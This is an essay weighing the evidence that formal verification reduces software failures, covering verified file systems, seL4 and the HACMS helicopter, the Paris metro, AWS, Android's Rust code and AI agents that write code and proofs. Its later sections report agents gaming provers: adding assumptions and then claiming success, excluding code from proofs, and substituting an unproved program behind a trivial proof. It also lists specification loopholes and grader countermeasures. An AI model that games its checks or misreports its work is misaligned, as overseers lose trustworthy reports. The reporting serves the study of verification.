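If a power cut interrupts a computer while it is saving a file, the file system must leave the disk in a sensible state. A program can also use the commands fsync and fdatasync to force its data onto the disk before it continues, and that data should then survive any later crash. FSCQ is a file system whose proofs cover crashes. *Certifying a Crash-safe File System* (Chen, 2016) describes it as the first file system with a precise specification for the core of the standard file operations, including fsync and fdatasync.

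A testing tool called B3 nonetheless found a way to lose data in FSCQ. It ran a short series of file operations, simulated a crash, and found a file empty although a program had called fdatasync on it. FSCQ's developers patched the code. The tool's creators traced the loss to an optimisation in unproved code that connected two programming languages. *Finding Bugs in File Systems with an Extensible Fuzzing Framework* (Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a different explanation, which it attributes to FSCQ's developers. The Linux manual is ambiguous about what fdatasync promises, and FSCQ's specification allowed the file to be either complete or empty after a crash, but nothing in between. The first explanation places the fault in the trusted base and the second treats it as a gap in the specification, so the theorem was true in either case.

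Kim and colleagues then used their tool, Hydra, to look for more. In FSCQ they found that a directory could disappear in a crash after a program had asked for it to be saved. A developer explained that the design should have prevented this, but that the proofs did not cover a particular mixture of two ways of writing to the disk. In Yxv6, another verified file system, renaming an empty directory could delete a directory that already had the new name, along with everything in it. A second fault could leave a file's new length unsaved. Yxv6's developers confirmed both faults and blamed unproved connecting code.

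| File system | Verified | Weeks of testing | New crash faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ext4 | No | 4 | 1 |
| F2FS | No | 4 | 3 |
| Btrfs | No | 8 | 4 |
| FSCQ | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yxv6 | Yes | 1 | 2 |

The verified file systems had fewer faults in total but more per week of testing, and neither comparison is fair. Testing found three faults in the verified systems in two weeks and eight in the unverified ones in 16 weeks, so the verified systems' weekly rate was three times as high. The weeks include time spent building and debugging the crash checker, which would have slowed the earlier tests. The unverified systems also do more, and people had used and tested them far more heavily, which would already have removed many of the faults that were easiest to find.

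B3 provides one very small comparison with equal testing effort. Its developers ran the same 300 short tests on six file systems and found two new faults in Btrfs, one in F2FS, one in FSCQ, and none in ext4, XFS or Yxv6. In this sample, the tests were as likely to find a new fault in a verified file system as in an unverified one. This doesn't contradict the compiler results, because the tests covered each whole file system, including the parts that nobody had proved.

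### How much of the total the proofs could cover

The searches of distributed systems and compilers found no faults of the kind that a finished proof excludes. After six years of processor time and eight months of expert attention, it is unlikely that many such faults remained, though some could have. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, points out that proof tools have unproved cores of their own, and that in Coq, the tool behind Verdi and Chapar, a programmer can easily tell the software to accept a statement without a proof.

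In the formula R(1 − ce), these studies suggest that e, the fraction of covered losses that the proof removes, is close to one. They also allow a rough guess at c, the share of losses that the proof covers. Of the 555 bugs in the four unverified distributed systems, 12 were in the protocol, so if every bug caused the same loss, a perfect proof of the protocol would have reduced total losses by only 2.2%. Data storage on individual machines accounted for 230 of the bugs and management tools for another 160.

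The true value of c could be much higher or lower, because a protocol fault might corrupt every copy of the data, while a fault in a management tool may only inconvenience an administrator. A team could also increase c by proving more of the system, as CompCert's developer did. For compilers, c was probably large to begin with, since 49 of GCC's 79 faults were in the middle end.

None of these studies recorded how often users ran into the faults or what the resulting failures cost. Yang and colleagues come closest, counting eight cases in which application developers had independently reported a fault that Csmith also found, which shows that some of these faults affected real work. But this count doesn't give a failure rate, and there is no corresponding figure for CompCert users.

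### seL4 and the attack on a helicopter

An attack on a complete system comes closer to measuring operational risk, because attackers can use any weakness they find, including those outside the proof. The best-known example involves seL4, a verified operating-system core that isolates programs running on the same computer.

seL4's developers describe what they proved in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. The main theorem is that the kernel's 10,000 lines of C behave only as the specification allows. Further theorems concern a written policy that states which programs may communicate. Under suitable settings, no program can gain more access than the policy gives it, change another program's data without permission, or learn about another program without permission. The last theorem excludes timing channels, in which a program leaks information through how long its actions take.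 When the article appeared, seL4 ran on several types of processor, but only one of them, ARMv7, had the complete set of proofs. A company that picked an Intel chip would have been using the famous kernel without all the theorems that made it famous.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 in its HACMS programme. It hired professional hackers to attack the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 the hackers gained enough control to crash the aircraft or send it anywhere. Researchers and Boeing engineers then rebuilt the software, using seL4 to divide the mission computer into compartments, one of which held the camera software. Only a small component that checked whether commands were genuine could pass them to the computer that flew the aircraft. The researchers also used a tool that generates both the code connecting the compartments and a proof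 that this code is correct. This addresses the layer where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the faults.

According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, the red team then had six weeks to break into the new version and failed. DARPA next let the hackers start inside the camera's compartment, and they could not get out. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with people on board while rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked it. The attack took over some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

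This result applies to AI more directly than most evidence about conventional software. An AI agent in a sandbox is in much the same position as the red team inside the camera's compartment, since both may try anything. The seL4 theorems make no assumptions about what the confined program does, so they hold however capable the program is. But they depend on correct settings and hardware, and they would not stop an agent from leaking information through timing.

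A sandbox also can't prevent harm through channels its designers deliberately left open. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that hackers might still have been able to interrupt the quadcopter's camera, though they could not reach its flight controls. It adds that the Little Bird helicopter can circle a point on the ground using a position calculated by its camera. Isolation would not ensure that this position was correct.

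DARPA describes the result more enthusiastically than the developers do, stating that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment. The developers write that much of the vehicles' software had no proof and that their tools did not yet provide an overall proof of security. For a similar design on a small quadcopter, they assumed that the encryption was sound and did not consider radio jamming. Fisher concludes more modestly in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that systems built with formal methods can be significantly more secure than current norms.

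Even that conclusion does not establish how much the proofs contributed. The original helicopter was an easy target because Boeing had designed it for safety rather than security. The team developed its methods on the quadcopter, where it rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code. It also divided the software into compartments, because an intruder could previously reach everything. Compartments and a thorough rewrite by security experts would have made either aircraft harder to attack even without proofs. To isolate the effect of the proofs, DARPA would have needed to give the same red team a third version of the helicopter, with the same compartments and a well-tested but unverified kernel.

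## Deployed systems and what practitioners report

The failures that owners see while running a system, possibly for decades, are a more direct measure of operational risk than any count of faults or a red team's attacks over a few weeks. But a record without failures is evidence that proof reduces risk only if the system was used a lot, somebody would have noticed a failure, and similar systems without proof did worse. Published records are often vague about use and rarely include a comparison with such systems.

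### Driverless trains in Paris

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened as a driverless line in October 1998. Slides from Atelier B (2001) describe a 7.2 km line with seven stations, carrying 25,000 passengers an hour in each direction. Engineers developed its safety-critical software with the B method. They started from an abstract mathematical description of what the software had to do and refined it in steps into something close to a program, proving at each step that the new version conformed to the previous one. A tool then translated the result into the programming language Ada.

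The proofs replaced some tests. In the slides, the B process includes integration and validation tests but no unit tests. Boulanger and Gallardo, in *Validation And Verification Of METEOR Safety Software*, add that RATP, the public company that runs the metro, drew up its own lists of tests for the finished software. So the line's record reflects both proof and testing.

According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2007), the program had 86,000 lines of Ada, and nobody found a bug in it after the proofs were complete, during validation, on-site testing or service. In 2007 it was still at version 1.0. Pfleeger and Hatton give a rate of 0.81 faults per thousand lines for CDIS after delivery. At that rate, a program of this size would have had about 70 faults, and at Praxis's best reported rate, three or four. However, the claim that nobody found a bug appears on the website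 of Atelier B, the tool that supports the B method, and a fault that no train ever triggered could have gone unnoticed. The program's size is also uncertain, since Bonvoisin's *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2017) gives 150,000 lines.

The 3/n rule applies to years of service as well as to requests. After nine years without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the line's software fails less than once every three years. CLEARSY, which distributes Atelier B, now claims over 25 years of reliability in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro*. That would lower the bound to about one failure every eight years, but the 25 years may cover more than one version of the software, since CLEARSY writes that engineers "initially" used B for it. Counting each train's computer separately would give a lower rate per computer, but to establish aviation's one failure in a billion hours, the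 line would have needed nearly 14,000 trains running day and night for all 25 years.

The closest comparison is with SACEM, an earlier computerised safety system on the RER A, another Paris line. Its developers followed a rigorous process and wrote more than 60,000 lines of code. Before it went into service in 1989, worries about its safety led engineers to build a formal model of the finished code, and Bonvoisin reports that they found and corrected about 20 unsafe scenarios. This suggests that a careful process can leave dangerous faults for formal methods to find. It doesn't show that line 14 was safer in service, because engineers found the SACEM scenarios before the system carried passengers, and line 14's count of zero excludes any mistakes that its own proofs exposed during development.

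RATP is also an unusually careful customer. French rules require an independent assessor for such systems, and RATP does its own assessment too, using separate tools to check the code and the configuration data. It might have run a safe metro without B. RATP judged B not fully adequate for the equipment that sets the trains' routes, partly because the language was so unfamiliar to signalling engineers, and used model checking instead. An AI product would also change far more often than software that stayed at version 1.0 for nine years, and each change would require new proofs.

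Airbus has replaced some of its unit tests with proofs about the same small parts of the code. It can therefore compare the cost of the two methods, but it can hardly compare their effect on failures, because critical aircraft software so rarely fails. The change also adds a risk of missing compiler errors that a unit test might have exposed by running the compiled program. A proof cannot detect these errors because it covers only the source code.

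### Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, has used formal methods more widely than most companies. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe how its techniques have expanded well beyond the specification language TLA+. For example, engineers used P, a modelling language designed to be easier for programmers, to check a change to the S3 storage service so that customers always read the latest version of their data. They reserve full proof mainly for critical security boundaries. Brooker and Desai report that these methods catch subtle bugs early, but give no failure rates.

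Failure rates might not reveal the benefit of formal methods. Brooker and Desai write that model checking allows cautious engineers to be "bolder" in their designs. On one database, it helped a team reduce the network round trips needed to commit a transaction from two to one and a half. If a team uses its added confidence to build a faster and more complicated system, failures may stay at the old level, and a study that counted only failures would show no benefit.

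Some of the benefit comes from precise documentation, which a team would have even if it never ran the model checker. An AWS team quoted by Brooker (2024) used TLA+ to understand, check and document its protocols, and found the precise documentation "perhaps the most useful".

#### Two ways of finding faults in Cedar

Cedar is the AWS project most like the refund function's permission check. It is a language for rules about who may do what, with an engine that allows or denies each request. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote a short model of Cedar in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. The team proved, among other things, that the model denies any request that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding a request always overrides a rule permitting it.

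Customers run a different program, written in Rust and about nine times as long as the model. The team hasn't proved that program correct. Every day, the team sends millions of random inputs to both the model and the Rust program and investigates any disagreement. It also tests the Rust program for general properties, such as whether a rule stays the same after being printed and read back in.

| Method | Applied to | Faults found | Example |
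|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Lean model | 4 | The validator, which checks rules before use, could run forever on some inputs |
| Comparison on random inputs | Model and Rust program | 10 | The two measured the length of a text differently |
| Random tests of general properties | Rust program | 11 | The formatter deleted some comments |

The table doesn't show that testing works better than proof. The Rust program is much larger than the model and includes components, such as the parser, that the team never modelled. Disselkoen and colleagues also say that the team found three of the 11 faults in the last row before it had finished the proof that covers them. As with SHOLIS, faults that either method could have found are credited to the one used first.

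Random testing did not reveal that the validator could run forever, because the tests were extremely unlikely to generate an input that triggered the problem. Neither testing nor the proofs caught a mistake in the Rust code for "in", the operation that decides whether a user belongs to a group. A mistake there could give the wrong person access, but the random inputs never triggered this one, and the proofs covered the Lean model, not the Rust code.

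The team found ten of the 25 faults because it had a formal model to compare with the product, and it could have found them without proving any theorems. In at least one of the ten, the model was wrong and the Rust program was right, so the comparison also tested the specification.

These findings apply well to AI agents, since a company could put Cedar between an agent and its payment system. But the faults were again found during development, and Disselkoen and colleagues do not report how often Cedar has failed for customers.

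#### The outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, customers in AWS's Northern Virginia region lost access to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Some of the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. Three copies of a program called the Enactor update those entries by applying the latest plan. The failure developed in four steps:

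1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then began to apply it unusually slowly.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and left DynamoDB's main entry empty.

The refund function that approved two £400 requests at once had the same kind of fault as DynamoDB. A model checker might have found the DynamoDB fault, but AWS had not modelled that part of the system.

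Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) reports that engineers built a TLA+ model after the DynamoDB outage and found no such fault in the original design. Later changes had introduced the fault, so a model of the original design would not have caught it. Most of the software faults behind the medical device recalls also arose during maintenance. A proof gate could have caught the DynamoDB fault only if it had covered this component and required a new check after every change. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that AWS now plans to use formal methods even for systems like this one.

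Such a check might have prevented the outage, but other factors determined how long it lasted. AWS restored DynamoDB's directory entries in under three hours. By then, the program that manages AWS's physical servers had so much work waiting that tasks expired before it could finish them, and it could not recover until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the program. Brooker and Desai call this kind of breakdown a metastable failure. They rank it among the most important causes of cloud outages and say that traditional formal models do not capture it well. The plans' long machine-generated names also slowed down the engineers who had to debug the system, according to a transcript of the AWS talk by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

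One outage is weak evidence of whether formal methods lower AWS's failure rate. To find out, we would need to compare outages in the modelled and unmodelled parts of its services, adjusting for how much each part is used. Outsiders can't make the comparison from public records, because AWS promises a public summary only for events with broad and significant impact.

### A narrow proof on every change to Android

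Google's Android operating system is a better comparison, though it involves a much weaker kind of proof. Programs in C and C++ can read or write memory they should not, and attackers exploit these errors to take control of devices. The compiler for Rust, a newer language also used in Android, rejects code unless it can establish that the code follows rules that exclude most such errors. It also adds checks that run with the program, for instance to stop it reading past the end of a list. In effect, every change to Rust code has to pass a small proof check, without anyone having to write a proof.

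Rust programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe" and use operations there that the compiler cannot check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory errors caused more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. The share declined steadily as Google wrote more of its new code in safer languages, and fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. His comparison between languages is more dramatic:

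| | Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines |
|---|---|
| C and C++, historical figure | About 1,000 |
| Rust, about 5 million lines | 0.2 |

The Rust figure comes from a single vulnerability, which Google fixed before any public release. Three years earlier, Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) had reported no Rust vulnerabilities. Google describes the improvement as more than a thousandfold, although the two vulnerability densities differ by a factor of about 5,000.

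Part of this gap must come from the age of the code. Attackers and researchers have had much longer to find vulnerabilities in Android's C and C++ code than in its Rust code. But age would explain the whole gap only if they had found just one in 5,000 of the Rust code's vulnerabilities so far. If they have found one in 100, the Rust code still has 50 times fewer vulnerabilities.

Differences between programmers are also an unlikely explanation, since Vander Stoep says that many Android developers write code in both languages. Google used Rust for low-level, security-sensitive components that it would otherwise have written in C++. But Google chose which components to write in Rust, and those may have differed from the others in ways that the figures don't show.

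The falling share of vulnerabilities caused by memory errors doesn't show whether other kinds of fault became rarer, because the share also falls when other vulnerabilities become more common, and Vander Stoep gives no separate count of those. He does report that, for medium and large changes, Google had to withdraw accepted changes about four times less often in Rust than in C++. Developers withdraw changes for many reasons besides memory errors, so this rate is a rough negative-control outcome. It suggests that Rust code was better in general, perhaps because the language prevents other mistakes too, or because the work was easier. Even if easier work explains the whole fourfold difference and reduced memory errors by the same factor, a 1,250-fold gap in vulnerabilities remains.

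Rust's unsafe blocks, the code its compiler checks least, contain about 200,000 lines. At the historical C and C++ rate, they would have had some 200 memory vulnerabilities, but they had one. Vander Stoep suggests that most of the compiler's checks still apply there, that programmers keep unsafe code in small enclosed units, and that it receives additional scrutiny. Some of Rust's advantage therefore seems to come from careful work as well as from the proof. The only vulnerability did occur in unsafe code, as we would expect if the compiler's checks matter, but it is a single case. If it had been equally likely to fall on any line of Rust, there would still have been a 4% chance of finding it in unsafe code.

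The Android figures are good evidence that an automatic check on every change can nearly eliminate one class of fault in a large commercial product. The check would work equally well on code written by an AI agent. But it covers only memory errors, which make up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, so eliminating those that remain would leave more than 80% of the vulnerabilities in place. The figures also count vulnerabilities rather than attacks, so they don't measure how much harm Rust has prevented.

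### What practitioners believe

Most engineers who have used formal methods have no comparison as good as Android's, but many have a favourable opinion of them. In *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) surveyed 216 practitioners and researchers and concluded that people regard formal methods as useful but hard to use. They didn't ask for failure rates, and they inferred usefulness largely from whether respondents intended to use the methods more than they had before. That intention indicates demand, but engineers may want to use a method because it is interesting, a customer requires it, or they expect it to help.

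Earlier surveys have similar limits. Gleirscher and Marmsoler report that a 1993 survey by Austin and Parkin received 111 responses from a sample of 444, and that a larger study by Woodcock and colleagues (2009) used questionnaires to collect data on 62 industrial projects. They classify the work of Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) as several case studies supported by opinion and experience. The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods consulted specialists, who know the techniques well but have often built their careers on them.

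Even an honest and representative survey would have trouble measuring the benefit, because teams that use proofs don't see what would have happened without them. Suppose each team finds 20 faults by proof, and later tests would have caught 19 of them. Every team can truthfully report that its proofs found 20 faults, and most will probably call the method a success. But only one of each team's faults would otherwise have reached customers, and that fault may have been too rare to cause a failure.

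Engineers can also underestimate the benefit of proof, because they remember the months they spent on it but have no record of the accidents it prevented. Selection makes survey results more uncertain, since responses may be less likely from teams that gave up on proof, like the one that built the badge reader, and from engineers who never needed it.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler's table of earlier work has 33 entries. They judged the attitude towards formal methods to be favourable in 15, neutral in 17 and unfavourable in one. Only ten entries are case studies or experiments, and only two of those, the CDIS study and the elevator experiment, compared faults or test results with and without formal methods. Both are among the neutral entries. In *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2019) call for wider use of formal methods for robots and autonomous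 systems, but they also write of "missing empirical evidence" for their effectiveness.

They also recall that Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program proof, asked, "How did software get so reliable without proof?" He and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie answered that better programming languages and compilers, defensive programming, inspection and testing had prevented many dangerous mistakes. Gleirscher and colleagues cite an estimate that the best combination of inspection, static analysis and testing removes up to 99% of defects. A company that already works this well has few defects left for a proof to remove, even if its engineers think highly of the method.

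## AI agents that write both the code and the proof

Writing proofs is much of what makes formal methods difficult. On SHOLIS, the naval helicopter system, engineers had to handle some 2,200 proof obligations that their software could not prove automatically. AI agents can now do nearly all of this work for small programs. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 423 specifications in Lean, the language AWS used to model Cedar, and allowed up to 50 calls to the model for each. It produced code with a valid proof for 95% of them. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports success on 92.7% of a benchmark of 782 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. In both studies, the agent received ready-made specifications.

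The agent works in a loop with the prover. For the refund function, it might go like this:

1. The agent writes the rule for refunds as a formal specification, unless a person has already done so.
2. It writes the code and adds annotations, which state what must hold at particular points and help the prover along.
3. The prover rejects the comparison s + c ≤ L because of the overflow, and reports an amount that triggers it.
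4. The agent rewrites the comparison as c ≤ L − s. The prover now objects that the subtraction could also overflow if s were negative. The agent adds a condition that s lies between 0 and L, which any program that calls the function must then guarantee.
5. The prover accepts every obligation, or the agent tries again until it runs out of time or money.

A mistaken proof does little harm here because the prover rejects it. The agent can therefore make hundreds of attempts without anyone reading them, and it doesn't have to be reliable to be useful. But people still have to decide whether the specification matches what users need and whether its assumptions hold. After step 4, for instance, someone must check that the payment system keeps s between 0 and L, unless a proof already covers that.

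### Security software in SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes using this loop to build security software at secunet, a German security company. The agents ran first on GPT-5.5 and then on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They wrote encryption routines, programs that set up secure connections, and a chat client in SPARK, the restricted language that Praxis used for SHOLIS. Philipp gave strategic hints and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs for the agents. The prover accepted 49,280 proof obligations across 77,700 lines of code, and Philipp also ran 1,600 tests.

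The number of proof obligations is a poor guide to how much the proofs cover. For the secure-connection protocols and the quantum-resistant encryption, the proofs show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads beyond the end of an array. Most proofs of correct output are for simpler parts, such as hash functions and the AES cipher. A single lookup table, whose specification a person wrote, accounts for a tenth of the obligations but only about 2% of the code.

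Philipp estimates that the agents cut the human time needed by a factor of 20 to 40 compared with verification by hand. The estimate is based on one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM. A junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours, a fortieth of that time. The ratio falls to about 20 if review and the time spent developing the agent's instructions are included.

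Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative. An experienced developer would presumably have been faster than a junior one. The ratio also leaves out the computing bill, although that was only €150 for FrodoKEM and two other components together. More importantly, the ratio covers writing the code as well as proving it. An agent that skipped the proof would also have saved most of those six weeks, so a company can't use the ratio to estimate how much a proof gate would add to the cost of agent-written software.

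#### Faults that survived the proofs

The prover accepted every proof obligation, but the software still had serious faults. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent's encoder packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest. The proofs ruled out crashes but did not cover whether the encoded message was correct. The smallest version passed its official test vectors, which are published inputs with known correct outputs, so only the vectors for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

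The agent also made a mistake in SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. The standard derives each encryption key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

    standard:   hash(K, H, X, session)
    agent:      hash(K, X, H, session)

The opening exchange doesn't depend on these keys, so it appeared to work. The connection between the agent's program and OpenSSH, a widely used program written by other people, failed at the first encrypted packet. If the agent had written both programs, it might have made the same swap in each, and a test between them would then have passed.

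Human review caught a different kind of problem. When the agent could not prove some obligations, it added commands that made the prover assume them, then reported success. Philipp forbade this, and the agent began excluding pieces of code from the proof instead. He could not ban all exclusions because some code, such as the networking code, has to stay outside the proof.

Philipp does not report how many faults each kind of check found, or how a version without proofs would have performed. The study therefore gives no estimate of c, the share of losses that the proofs cover, or of e, the fraction of those covered losses that the proofs remove. The proofs did not cover the faults he describes, which was also true of most faults in verified systems written by people.

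### Vero: whole repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much larger tasks. The researchers translated parts of 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 formal specifications in total. An agent had 90 minutes per project to write every required function and prove that the code met every specification. If it left even one specification unproved, it failed the whole project, as it would at a proof gate.

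| Agent | Projects completed, of 43 | Specifications proved | Cost per completed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 | 87% | $106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 60% | $248 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 | 65% | $464 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 47% | $317 |

These scores will soon be out of date, but we may learn something more lasting from the specifications the agents failed to prove. In one project, a blockchain savings contract called piggybank, every agent proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the same six. The 17 each concern a single call to the contract, for example that a negative deposit fails. The other six concern any series of calls, for example that the contract's recorded balance always matches the blockchain's. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be proving that each approval is correct but not that a year's approvals stay within budget.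 A company that relaxed its gate to accept 87% of the proofs might have no proof of the properties it cares about most.

Some specifications were also faulty, even though people had reviewed them. Ye and colleagues found 38 faulty specifications in nine projects by letting agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program violated it. One specification required a decoder to accept "=" as padding, while another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A", a range that includes "=". Eighteen of the 38 were mistranslated, and 17 omitted a necessary condition, such as that two inputs have the same length. Ye and colleagues repaired all 38, but their first repairs to four of them were also wrong.

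The faulty specifications made up about 1.4% of the total, but this method finds only specifications that are too strict. One that is too weak is easy to satisfy, so nobody can prove it impossible. For example, the munkres project assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The original program uses a fast but intricate algorithm. Three of the four agents instead wrote a program that tries every possible assignment, which is much easier to prove correct. With 20 workers there are over two quintillion assignments, so the program would never finish in practice. It still met all 19 specifications because none limited the running time.

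People took between several hours and a few days to prepare a project, and spent much of that time reviewing translations and specifications. At professional wages, this work could easily cost more than the best agent, which cost $106 per completed project. If so, the specification is now the main expense because proofs have become cheaper.

### What agents achieve without proof

Agents have also reduced the work that ordinary assurance takes. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite ten Linux utilities in C from their manuals, without writing any proofs. Agents turned each manual into a checklist and a set of tests, then designed and wrote the program. Other agents checked the program against the manual, searched it for security faults, and sent it back for repair until they had no serious findings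 left or reached a limit on the number of rounds.

Shafique and colleagues then fed random inputs to the agents' versions and to the latest human-written ones, and traced each crash or hang to its cause. They found 19 distinct failures in the human-written versions and five in the agents'.

The causes of the failures matter more for proof than the totals. According to the failure descriptions, nine of the 19 failures in the human-written utilities came from invalid memory access in the utility's own code. Proving that code free of run-time errors, as Philipp's agents did for their encryption code, would have prevented those nine. A similar proof of the agent-written utilities' own code would have prevented none of their five failures, because three came from existing libraries and the other two were calculations so slow that they looked like hangs.

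| | Human-written versions | Agent-written versions |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 15 | 2 |
| Hangs | 4 | 3 |
| Failures that a proof of no run-time errors in the utility's own code would clearly prevent | 9 | 0 |

The same proof might look very effective for human-written C and useless for code from a well-organised team of agents. It would have prevented none of the five failures in the agent-written utilities, but with so few failures, that could be chance. Even if such a proof could prevent 45% of failures in agent-written utilities, there would be a 5% chance that it would prevent none of the five. Still, anyone who tests a proof gate against careless coding will probably overestimate its benefit to a company whose agents already test and review their work.

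The random tests counted only crashes and hangs, not wrong answers. This may have made the agents' versions look better than they were, because some avoided crashes by doing less. The agents' version of `tnftp`, a file-transfer program, silently discards accented letters and other non-ASCII characters typed at its prompt. Their version of `less`, a program for reading text files, accepted 11 options that had no effect. Those options were still there after four rounds of audit, while the program passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests.

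The worst case was make, which programmers use to build other software. It passed all its agent-written tests and more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this when they tried to use it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages. The repairs took about another week. A formal specification might have exposed the missing features, but only if it had covered them. An agent that overlooks a feature when turning a manual into tests could also overlook it when turning the manual into a specification.

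### How a wrong program can pass the prover

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, illustrate the problem with a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification demands nothing of the result, or only that it not be negative, the prover will accept a function that always returns 0. An agent could exploit several other loopholes in the same task:

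| What the specification requires of the result | A wrong program that the prover accepts | Its answer for 5, 3, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Return 0 | 0 |
| At least 0 | Return 0 | 0 |
| At least as large as every number in the list | Add up the numbers, ignoring minus signs | 15 |
| The largest number, provided the list is in descending order | Return the first number | 5 |
| The largest number, but the agent tells the prover to assume that the result is correct | Return 0 | 0 |
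| A number from the list that is at least as large as every other, for any list that isn't empty | None | |

The last specification is complete, so only a correct program can satisfy it. Someone who sees only the prover's verdict can't distinguish that specification from the other five.

Vempaty and colleagues ran an existing method for producing verified Python with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 simple programming tasks, ten times each. The prover accepted 99.1% of the resulting programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs included any requirement on their result, and only 1.9% linked that requirement to a definition in the specification. The method's instructions did not require either, so these low rates aren't evidence that the agent was cheating. But they mean that the 99.1% acceptance rate is almost no evidence of whether the programs are correct.

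Several checks can close these loopholes:

- **Missing requirements.** A short program can reject code unless its stated requirement refers to a definition in the approved specification. Vempaty and colleagues report that this takes less than a hundredth of a second, but a definition that is always true would pass.
- **Weak requirements.** *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) converts specifications into checks that a computer can run on examples. A tester can then supply a list with a wrong answer, such as 15 for the list above, and see whether the specification rejects it.
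- **Narrow conditions.** The tester can also supply valid inputs, such as a list in no particular order, and confirm that the specification covers them.
- **Altered specifications.** Vero's grader copies the agent's work into a fresh version of the project, which restores any specification the agent has changed. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) applies a similar rule during training, where the specification must come back unchanged.
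- **Added assumptions.** Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof. Vero's grader normally accepts only three standard ones, and it rejected 368 results on this ground. Many of these relied on a shortcut that skips Lean's small trusted checker, even though the claim itself might be true.

One agent got around most of these checks while Ye and colleagues were developing Vero. The task was to find the route through a network with the lowest total weight. The agent defined its function as "whatever answer the specification asks for", which made the proofs trivial, and then told the compiler to run a different, ordinary program. That program gave the same answers as the reference on 20,440 test networks, so testing could not reveal the substitution. The proofs were valid but did not cover the program that would run. Vero's grader now bans the command that made the substitution possible.

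A specification written without tricks may still be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues' own method accepts code only if at least one of its proved requirements refers to a definition in the specification, but on two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. An agent's model of existing code can be wrong too. *Specula* (2026) reports that agents writing TLA+ models often omit important behaviour and allow states the real system never reaches.

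The published faults in agent-written, machine-verified programs, including Philipp's, were found in tests during research and development. There seems to be no published record yet of how often such programs fail in use.

### Proof and tests on the same tasks

There also seems to be no published study that randomly assigned agents to a proof gate or a test gate on the same tasks and compared the failures that followed, although agents would make such a trial fairly cheap. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) runs three case studies with and without feedback from provers and similar tools, but it judges the results largely by whether they satisfy those same tools, which favours the agents that received the feedback.

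The closest comparison is *SWE-Proof*, by Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026). They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix the problems described in 500 real reports from open-source Python projects. The agent could run each project's own tests, but they judged its fixes with a separate set of hidden tests. In some conditions the agent also had a prover and wrote its own specification, and in others it received a correct specification. They used three provers, so most of their results for formal specifications are ranges.

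| What the agent had | Passed the hidden tests | Passed the tests and a stricter check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem report | 85.0% | 58.2% | Other agents search for inputs on which the fix goes wrong |
| A prover and its own formal specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% | Proof against the agent's own specification |
| A prover and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% | Proof against the correct specification |
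| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% | Other agents search for inputs on which the fix goes wrong |

Asking the agent to write a specification and prove its code did not improve its results on the hidden tests, and the proofs filtered out few bad fixes. In the first condition, the search for bad inputs rejected almost a third of the fixes that had passed the tests, although some of these may have differed from the official fix only in ways that didn't matter. If the fixes in the second condition were about as faulty, the agent's proofs caught almost none of the bad ones.

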